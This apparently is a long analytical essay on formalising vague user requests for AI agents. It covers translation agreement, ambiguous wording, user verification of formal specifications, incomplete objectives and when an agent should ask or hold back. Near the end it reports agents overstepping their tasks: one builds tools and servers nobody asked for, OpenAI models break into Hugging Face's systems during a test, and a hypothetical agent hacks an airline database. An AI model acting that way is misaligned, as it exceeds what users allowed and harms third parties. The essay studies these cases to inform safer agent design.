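| Robot instructions | 87.8% | 86.2% |
| Robot instructions, ambiguous ones removed or reworded | 96.4% | 93.4% |
| Synthetic sentences | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| Synthetic sentences, ambiguous ones removed | 100% | 97.4% |

Removing the ambiguous examples raised the scores far more than comparing translations did. Comparing translations could not have shown the models which reading the dataset's creators had chosen.

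### When translators make the same mistake

Translations can also agree because they share an error. Dai and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and returns −1 if there is none. Of 30 translations by the model Qwen3.6-Flash, 5 were correct, but 8 made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list, so a program that picked the most common meaning would pick the wrong one.

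Their remedy is to make the model translate the request into two different formal languages:

1. The model writes ten draft formulas.
2. A program cuts every draft into pieces in two different ways, and each set of pieces becomes the vocabulary of a small language. Both languages can express every draft, but never with the same structure.
3. The model translates the request ten times in each language.
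4. The program accepts a translation only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

Dai and colleagues call such languages *contrapuntal*, after musical counterpoint, which combines independent melodies. They hope that a model working with different pieces is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

They tested the method on two sets of programming tasks, the harder of which is LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if the solver confirmed at least 80% of the correct examples and rejected none, and if the specification caught every buggy program in the test. The table gives the share of accepted specifications that were correct.

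| Tasks | Model | Accept every translation | Accept the most common meaning | Accept agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 42% | 52% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, with reasoning | 49% | 70% | 81% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 9% | 28% | 50% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, with reasoning | 32% | 61% | 69% |

The method accepted a specification for only 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73% and 49% for choosing the most common meaning. The lower rates are justified, since the drafts included a correct formula for only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks.

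Even so, about half of what it accepted from GPT-5.4 mini was wrong. On HumanEval+, two wrong translations had the same meaning 25% of the time when they were in the same language and 22% of the time when they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rates were 10% and 6%. The new languages therefore removed only some of the overlap between errors. Both models are small, and a stronger one would probably make fewer errors.

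They also revealed an ambiguity that voting had hidden. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but doesn't specify the answer when the first word is empty. Of 22 usable direct translations, 13 had the same meaning, which gives yes for an empty word, and only 2 had the meaning that gives no. In one of the new languages, 8 of 10 translations gave no, while in the other all 10 gave yes. The user can settle the ambiguity by answering one exact question, whether the result for an empty word should be yes or no.

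### Agreement about a vague word

Suppose that every translator turns "reasonable" into "at most 6 hours". The solver proves the translations equivalent and the comparison reports no problem, even though the user never mentioned 6 hours. The translators have all chosen the same acceptable reading, so none of them has made a mistake.

The published examples mostly support this worry. The comparisons caught questions with a few exact answers, such as whether 200 belongs to the lower range or whether an empty word counts. Vague words often passed through untouched:

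- One dialysis requirement applies if the concentration of a fluid is "incorrect". VERIMED flagged it, and the model spelled out what the machine must do, but "incorrect" is still undefined in the version on which all five translations agree. They probably all used the same yes-or-no variable for it.
- Saha and colleagues also translated Virginia's driving laws. The law on aggressive driving lists behaviour such as speeding and following too closely. The final formula reduces all of it to one yes-or-no variable, "aggressive driving", which must never be true.
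- Another law tells drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". The formula requires them to do so "eventually", so a driver who takes ten minutes complies.

To check the formulas for the driving laws, human reviewers looked at one sequence of events forbidden by each formula. For 89 of 106 laws, most reviewers agreed that the sequence broke the law. This test can reveal a formula that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient, like the one with "eventually".

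In these examples the translators shared a label or dropped the vague phrase, whereas in the flight example they share a number. A shared number also seems likely in practice, because in Tabach's experiment a model's typical response to "slightly more" was the same 50% share as for three other weak words. Shared habits can also hide plain ambiguity. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, asked six language models for code to copy a file from one path to another. Both paths were meant to be on the same remote computer, but all six models wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer to the remote one.

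Comparing translations does reveal vagueness when the translators choose different numbers. If they pick 5, 6 and 8 hours, the solver returns journeys whose lengths fall between those limits. NeuroSTAR's four initial formulas were equivalent for only 25% of the driving laws, compared with 87% of the robot instructions, although the laws are also about 30 times as long. But such a difference looks just like an ambiguity, and one answer from the user doesn't remove it. A user who accepts a seven-hour journey has ruled out cutoffs of 5 and 6 hours without choosing between 8 and 9.

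A simpler test would catch many of the cases that comparison misses. A program could list every number in the formalization that doesn't appear in the request or in a document the request relies on. When VERIMED's model replaced "permissible limits" with 12.5 and 16.0, it could take both numbers from another requirement in the same set. The 6 in "at most 6 hours" had no such source, and neither did the limit of 50 records in the Cedar rules. The program could also list yes-or-no variables with vague names, such as "incorrect". It would still miss the "eventually" case, because nothing in that formula reflects the vague phrase.

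### Can users check a formal text?

If only the user can confirm a formalization, the user has to be able to understand it. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) examines this problem for cloud access policies, which are formal rules about who may open which files. Its tool, PolicySummarizer, generates a pattern that describes exactly which files a policy makes available. A language model then shortens the pattern, and the tool measures how closely the short version matches the exact one. If the match is below a chosen threshold, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. In one example, it reduced a pattern of over 4,000 characters to a single line describing two groups of files.

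Forty-one people, most of whom had some experience of such policies, answered four questions using the policy text and then answered them again using the tool.

| Question | Correct from the policy text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name something it allows outside the reports folder | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| What did a change to the policy add? | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
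| What did the change remove? | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The right answer to the last two questions was "nothing", because the old and new policies were worded differently but equivalent. Everyone read the policy text first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the score on the hardest question to about 70%.

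The study is good evidence that people can see what a formal text allows when a reliable program describes it. Because the researchers set the scenarios, the study didn't test whether people can tell that a policy matches their own wishes. The same limitation would apply if a similar program summarised a payment mandate.

The description of what a policy does has to come from an exact calculation. Language models tested by Vatsa and colleagues explained policies fluently and consistently, but even the reasoning models, all from 2025 or earlier, correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a particular request only 59–68% of the time. A user who approves a model's explanation may therefore be approving something the policy doesn't do.

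Councilman and colleagues would instead have users read the specification itself, in a formal language that resembles English. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up computers remotely. One of its queries reads:

`copy files with glob="*.war" from remote /tmp to controller /backup`

The words "remote" and "controller" determine the answer to the question that all six models got wrong. The query language also hides technical details. A user can ask for "numpy", and a knowledge base supplies the package's name on each operating system, which few users would know.

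The case for such a language is that a user with no training can confirm a query written in it, but Councilman and colleagues haven't tested this on users. They wrote the queries for their evaluation by hand, and with those queries Astrogator accepted 83% of correct programs and rejected 92% of incorrect ones. Of the 70 incorrect programs it accepted, 49 were for copying a file on the remote computer. Code that takes the file from the wrong computer still gives the right result if that computer has an identical file. Astrogator's output includes such assumptions, so a user could object to them, but the evaluation had no users.

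A formal version that reads like English is particularly risky when the request contains vague words. If the knowledge base defined "reasonable" as at most 6 hours, the user would read "cheapest reasonable flight", recognise their own request and approve it without seeing the 6-hour limit. Package names are safe to hide because the correct ones don't depend on the user, but the text should show the cutoff for "reasonable", which does.

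### Judging cases instead of formulas

Vatsa and colleagues describe a dilemma they call the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. If a user can give a complete and unambiguous specification, ordinary software can translate it and no language model is needed. If the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's interpretation against. This overlooks people who couldn't write a specification but can still recognise a wrong result.

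TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, relies on that ability. It writes several candidate programs, finds inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether one of the outputs is right. For example, a user who wants the elements shared by [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] can reject [2, 2] to show that each element should appear only once. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used programming benchmarks, but real people judged the cases, unlike in the tests of VERIMED and NeuroSTAR.

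*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) uses the same kind of question to choose between two likely translations of a condition on a program. With a fairly small model, the system raised the share of its answers that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset. In these tests, a program that already had the right answer replaced the user, so it could always answer at once, whereas a traveller asked about a six-hour flight may hesitate.

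An experiment could test whether a user's approval is good evidence that a formal version matches their request. As in the proposed experiment on users' cutoffs, participants would first judge flights for a trip of their own, and would judge some flights twice. A few days later, each would see a formal version of their request. Half would see a version that fits their earlier choices, and half would see one with an error, such as a missing condition. Some would read it in an English-like language, some as an exact summary, and some as a list of flights that it accepts and rejects. The researchers would count how often people approved a wrong version in each format.

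To test vague words, researchers could show one group a 5-hour limit on journeys and a similar group a 9-hour limit. If 80% of each group approved, most people would be accepting whichever limit they saw, and their approval would be weak evidence that the limit matched what they meant. If people instead rejected limits that conflicted with their earlier choices, an agent could rely on their approval, except for journeys they had judged differently when asked a second time.

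## What to do with the part that stays informal

A user can carefully check and approve a specification and still get a bad flight, because the specification covers only part of what they wanted. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent improving the listed features makes the unlisted ones worse, eventually by enough to outweigh any gain.

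### Features left out of the objective

Their model has a person, a robot and a world with *L* attributes that the person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The person can't list every attribute, so they give the robot an objective that covers only *J* of them. The robot then improves those as far as it can.

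One of their examples is a company's system for recommending content. The company cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The company lists only the first two, which are easier to measure. The table shows the example with an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below 0.

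| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | about 7 | about 7 | 0 | 0 | about 14 |

The company gains at first, because it started with little revenue and plenty of diversity. After the midpoint, it loses more from the drop in diversity than it gains from the added revenue, but the robot's objective keeps rising.

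Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two results about the end of this process:

1. If the robot reaches a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one a little further and use the resources to raise a listed attribute.
2. Name any level of total value, however low. Full optimization of an incomplete objective ends at or below that level if some unlisted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person.

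When the condition in the second result holds, the reason is usually diminishing returns. The more revenue the company has, the less another unit is worth compared with what it displaces.

Flights can show the same pattern. Suppose the search also returned flight F, at £45 and three hours. F is cheaper than every other flight and at least as fast, so it ranks first under any method that uses only price and time. But F is the first leg of a ticket to a more distant city, and the traveller has to leave the airport at the connection. A checked suitcase would travel on without them, and the airline may cancel their flight home. F's low price and its faults have the same cause, so a search for low prices tends to find such fares.

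### Remedies in the model

The simplest remedy is to make the robot leave every unlisted attribute unchanged. Any gain on the listed attributes is then a real gain, provided the objective values them as the person does. The remedy is difficult to apply because the robot would have to protect many things that nobody has told it about.

The other remedy is to let the person check on the robot at regular intervals and change its objective or switch it off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this alone guarantees nothing, because the robot could badly damage an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain on a listed one. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. They get a better result by assuming that the robot wastes nothing and lowers an unlisted attribute only as far as the listed ones require. The person then lists the attributes where a small improvement currently matters most.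 If the robot moves slowly enough for the person to update the list in time, each step leaves the person better off. In the content example, the company could safely list revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, and would then have to stop.

Combining both remedies works even better in theory. If the person repeatedly lists the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the robot holds all the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state.

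### Small tasks are safer

An agent that books one flight from a list of four doesn't fit the model well. It makes a single choice and stops, while the theorems describe the result of unlimited optimization. It also can't make a flight worse to save money, so the user can do no worse than the worst flight on the list. A signed maximum price limits the loss further. The early gains in the content example suggest that a little optimization of an incomplete objective can benefit the user.

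People also delegate small tasks to each other with incomplete instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that human contracts are usually, and perhaps unavoidably, incomplete, and that external structure fills the gaps. A human travel agent knows without being told that clients want to keep their luggage, and would lose business by forgetting this. The paper proposes research on building AI that can draw on this structure as people do.

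Greater scale and freedom of action make the booking more like the model. If agents book millions of trips by price and time alone, airlines have a reason to cut everything else. An agent with a browser and a command line can also act outside the list of flights. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that finds a flight sold out and breaks into the airline's database to force a reservation. The damage can then be worse than booking the worst flight on the list.

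An agent that treats its specification as incomplete can ask the user, offer several alternatives, or avoid actions that would cause serious problems if its interpretation is wrong.

### Acting, asking or waiting

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked out a rule for when to ask in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His system, LookOut, read each email that a user opened and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It could fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing. The expected utility of acting is

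- *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, not wanted),

where *u* measures how good each outcome is for the user. The same formula applies to asking and waiting, and the system chooses the option with the highest result. The next table uses invented utilities.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 1 |

With these numbers, LookOut should wait if *p* is below 0.4, ask if it is between 0.4 and 0.75, and act if it is higher. Suppose the user is concentrating on something else, which lowers both utilities for asking by 0.1. LookOut should then ask only if *p* is between 0.5 and 0.625. If both utilities fall by 0.2 instead, it should never ask, and should act if *p* is above about 0.56 and otherwise wait.

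LookOut's users could set the utilities or just the two thresholds. Horvitz also measured how long people spent reading a message before they turned to the calendar. They took longer with longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before making its offers.

### The price of a question

The same reasoning shows how much it is worth, in pounds, to ask the user "Is six hours all right for this trip?" As in the earlier calculation, there is an 80% chance that it is, and an unreasonable journey costs the user £*L*. If *L* is £100, booking flight B without asking has an expected cost of £130. If the agent asks, it books B for £110 in 80% of cases and C for £150 in the rest, which averages £118, so the question is worth £12.

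| *L* | Lowest expected cost without asking | Expected cost after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £118 (B) | £118 | £0 |
| £100 | £130 (B) | £118 | £12 |
| £150 | £140 (B) | £118 | £22 |
| £200 | £150 (B or C) | £118 | £32 |
| £500 | £150 (C) | £118 | £32 |

The question is never worth more than £32, however much the user hates long journeys, because the agent can always buy a clearly reasonable flight for £150. Below £40, the question is worth nothing, because the user would be better off with B whatever the answer.

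These values assume a reliable and immediate answer. If the user's reply has a 10% chance of being wrong because they haven't thought about it properly, the £12 falls to £7.60. Waiting can also lower the value. If there is a 3 in 8 chance that B sells out before the user replies, the question is worth nothing.

The agent has to weigh this value against the cost of interrupting the user. Horvitz's principles include "considering the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly". A user who adds "and don't bother me" to the flight request raises that cost, perhaps above £12, in which case the agent should book B without asking.

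"Arrange the meeting, but don't bother them" is harder to clarify. The agent can ask the user about reminders fairly easily, but the invitees know best whether a second reminder would bother them. Asking ten invitees means sending ten messages, each of which could be the kind of bother the user wanted to avoid. The agent can't judge how much its question would bother them without first interpreting "bother", the word it wants to ask about.

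### Agents that ask badly

In *Turning Intent into Specifications* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested how well agents choose their questions. Their benchmark, SpecBench, has 50 software projects, each with a short request and a list of 80 design decisions. A language model plays one of 48 kinds of user and chooses the options that user would prefer. The agent sees the request and a summary of the user's earlier conversations. It can ask up to five or ten questions before predicting the user's choices.

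| Agent | Cases in which ten questions gave better predictions than none | Stopped asking early |
|---|---|---|
| Buddy | 92% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 80% | 1% |
| Cursor | 78% | 3% |
| Gemini CLI | 61% | 17% |

Gemini CLI often stopped asking questions before it understood the user, although it was instructed to continue until it was confident. Claude Code and Cursor used nearly every question available. That made sense when they had 80 decisions to predict, but they did the same when they only had to write a specification, where extra questions added little and sometimes made the result worse.

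Buddy, the researchers' own agent, creates three simulated users, one with everything known about the real user, one with a fifth of that removed and one without the profile. If all three confidently choose the same option, Buddy accepts it without asking. Buddy asked the fewest questions when writing specifications, and language-model judges gave its work an average of 4.28 out of 5, against 4.24 for Claude Code. The reduction in questions is more impressive than the difference in quality. One weakness is that the three simulated users run on one model, so they can agree on "at most 6 hours" for the same reason that several translations can. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that the "real" users were simulated.

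Training doesn't fully prevent assistants from ending their clarifying questions too soon. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), assistants prepare to generate images for simulated users with unstated preferences. After training, assistants that could choose when to stop asked questions in most conversations but stopped before using all the questions they were allowed.

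Good answers are also of little use if the agent can't write them down correctly. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 ask a simulated developer questions, with a limit of either three or ten, before a model wrote a specification in Lean, a language for statements that a computer can check. The simulated developer could see the correct specification. When GPT-5.6 wrote the final version, the share of correct specifications on 189 tasks rose by as much as 6.3 percentage points, to 65.6%. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote it, the share fell at both limits. Travellers would be harder to learn from because they have no correct specification to consult.

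### Listing several readings

An agent can also give several answers to an unclear request. Saparina and Lapata (2025, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*) trained a small language model to list up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. For example, a user asks a database to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the model should write two database queries and explain which interpretation each one follows.

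Training rewarded the model for covering every valid answer when a question was ambiguous and for not adding needless answers when the question was clear. The table shows how often each method found every valid answer to an ambiguous database question.

| Method | Found every valid answer |
|---|---|
| Small model with instructions to list interpretations | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with the same instructions | 16.0% |
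| Trained model, asking an open question first | 63.4% |
| Trained model, listing interpretations | 74.1% |

The last comparison slightly disadvantages asking questions, because the training was for listing interpretations and a simulated user answered the questions. Some failures came from questions about the wrong ambiguity. The researchers also sampled ten answers to each question from the untrained model without mentioning ambiguity, and the ten never included all the valid answers. An agent that compares repeated translations from one model could miss ambiguities in the same way.

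The trained model sometimes listed too many readings. On average, only 41% of its answers to clear questions about a passage of text were right. Saparina and Lapata consider extra readings safer than silently choosing a wrong one, but they didn't test which format people prefer.

An agent limited to five readings can still handle "reasonable", which has hundreds of possible cutoffs, by listing flights instead of cutoffs. Flights B and C cover every cutoff from 5 to 10 hours. The agent can buy only one of them, so the list becomes a multiple-choice question and takes some of the user's attention. But it can reveal more than the question about six hours. If the list gives each flight's full conditions, the user may notice that flight F would send their suitcase to another city, a problem they would never have thought to mention.

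### Holding back

An agent that can't wait for an answer may be able to choose an action that the user can undo. Suppose flight B is available with free cancellation for an extra £5. The agent books it for £115 and sends the user the itinerary. If six hours is too long, the user cancels, loses the £5 and buys C for £150. With an 80% chance that the user keeps B, the average cost is £123. That is £5 more than asking first, but B can't sell out while the agent waits for a reply. It is £7 less than booking an ordinary ticket when *L* is £100. The calculation assumes that C is still available at the same price and that the user reads the itinerary in time to cancel, since otherwise the extra £5 is wasted.

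Many actions can't be undone. The agent can withdraw an invitation, but it can't undo waking someone with a phone call. With messages, the agent can hold back by writing a draft or waiting until morning.

An agent can also hold back by doing only the part of a task that it is sure about. When LookOut couldn't identify the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, so that users have less to undo.

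An agent can also search less hard for the best result. Suppose 1 fare in 100 has a hidden fault like F's, and these fares are always cheaper than sound ones. If the agent takes the cheapest of 10 fares, it has about a 10% chance of getting a faulty one. With 500 fares, the chance is over 99%. About 5 of the cheapest 50 of those 500 are faulty, so picking at random from the 50 lowers the chance to about 10%, though the user pays somewhat more for the ticket. Satisficing, or taking the first fare that is good enough, gives the same protection only if the agent doesn't start with the cheapest fare.

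Most of the recent evidence that agents should hold back comes from cases where they didn't. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to find the cause of a stray scroll bar. It opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a web server before it found the bug. None of that did any harm, but he hadn't asked for it. A worse case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier, 2026) describes this as an agent trying to do well on a test by stealing the answers. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. These cases show what an agent may do in pursuit of an ordinary goal, but they don't show how much reversible actions or weaker searches would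 have helped.

### The genie coefficient

Schneier and Raghavan want to measure such behaviour with a "genie coefficient", named after the Gini coefficient of inequality. They distinguish two ways to grant a wish badly. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who gave King Midas his golden touch, takes the words too literally, like an agent that is asked for a coffee and buys a plantation. A "golem" genie achieves the right result but causes damage along the way, like the agent that hacks the airline. The coefficient excludes plain failure and prompt injection.

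One proposed standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. A test of whether agents meet it would give them real tools in a sealed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody can complete honestly. It would run each model inside different supporting software to find out which limits on the model's freedom work. The score would depend on the agent's worst behaviour and how much harm that behaviour would do. It would also have to count useful work, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing every task or asking endless questions.

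Weighting errors by harm makes a large difference. Suppose one agent books a slightly overlong flight on 20 trips out of 100, costing £10 each time, while another books 99 perfect flights and breaks into an airline's database once. A simple count of errors favours the second agent.

The proposal has no formula yet, and its definition changes between essays. In the first, the coefficient is the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. Taken literally, this would give a perfect score to a genie that follows the words exactly. Schneier's second essay defines it as the gap between people's words and their meaning, which would be the same for every agent. *AIs as Modern Genies* has the best version, in which the coefficient measures how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. This version would measure how an agent handles the part of a request that stays informal.

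EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. SpecBench supports the objection, though it scores predictions and written specifications, not the side effects of actions. A deeper limitation is that "what a reasonable person would take the request to mean" is also a judged condition. Judges would agree about the hacked database, but they might split over a six-hour flight as evenly as the students did over the man of 5 feet 11 inches. The coefficient therefore works better for gross departures from intent than for borderline cases.

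### What would settle the choice

The best response depends partly on what causes the losses. An itinerary can reveal problems that nobody listed, which a question about journey time can't do. Suppose flight B has a 1 in 20 chance of a hidden fault that would cost the user £300, and C has none. With *L* at £100, asking about the six hours and then booking costs £130 on average. Booking B with free cancellation costs £135 on average if the user never notices the fault and about £125 if they always do. Booking with free cancellation is therefore better than asking a free question if users notice more than about half of such faults.

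Researchers could measure that share with travellers planning their own trips. They would plant faults in some fares and randomly assign each traveller to an agent that asks one question, one that shows two or three flights with their conditions, or one that makes a refundable booking. They would record how many faults the travellers noticed, how long they took, and how much they would pay afterwards to change the booking.

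Such a trial would provide little evidence about rare disasters. Even after 300 trips without a break-in, the true rate could still be one in a hundred. Measuring how often an agent goes that far requires tests that deliberately tempt it, as Schneier and Raghavan propose. Until an agent has done well on such tests, limiting its tools and spending is safer than relying on it to recognise when it should ask.
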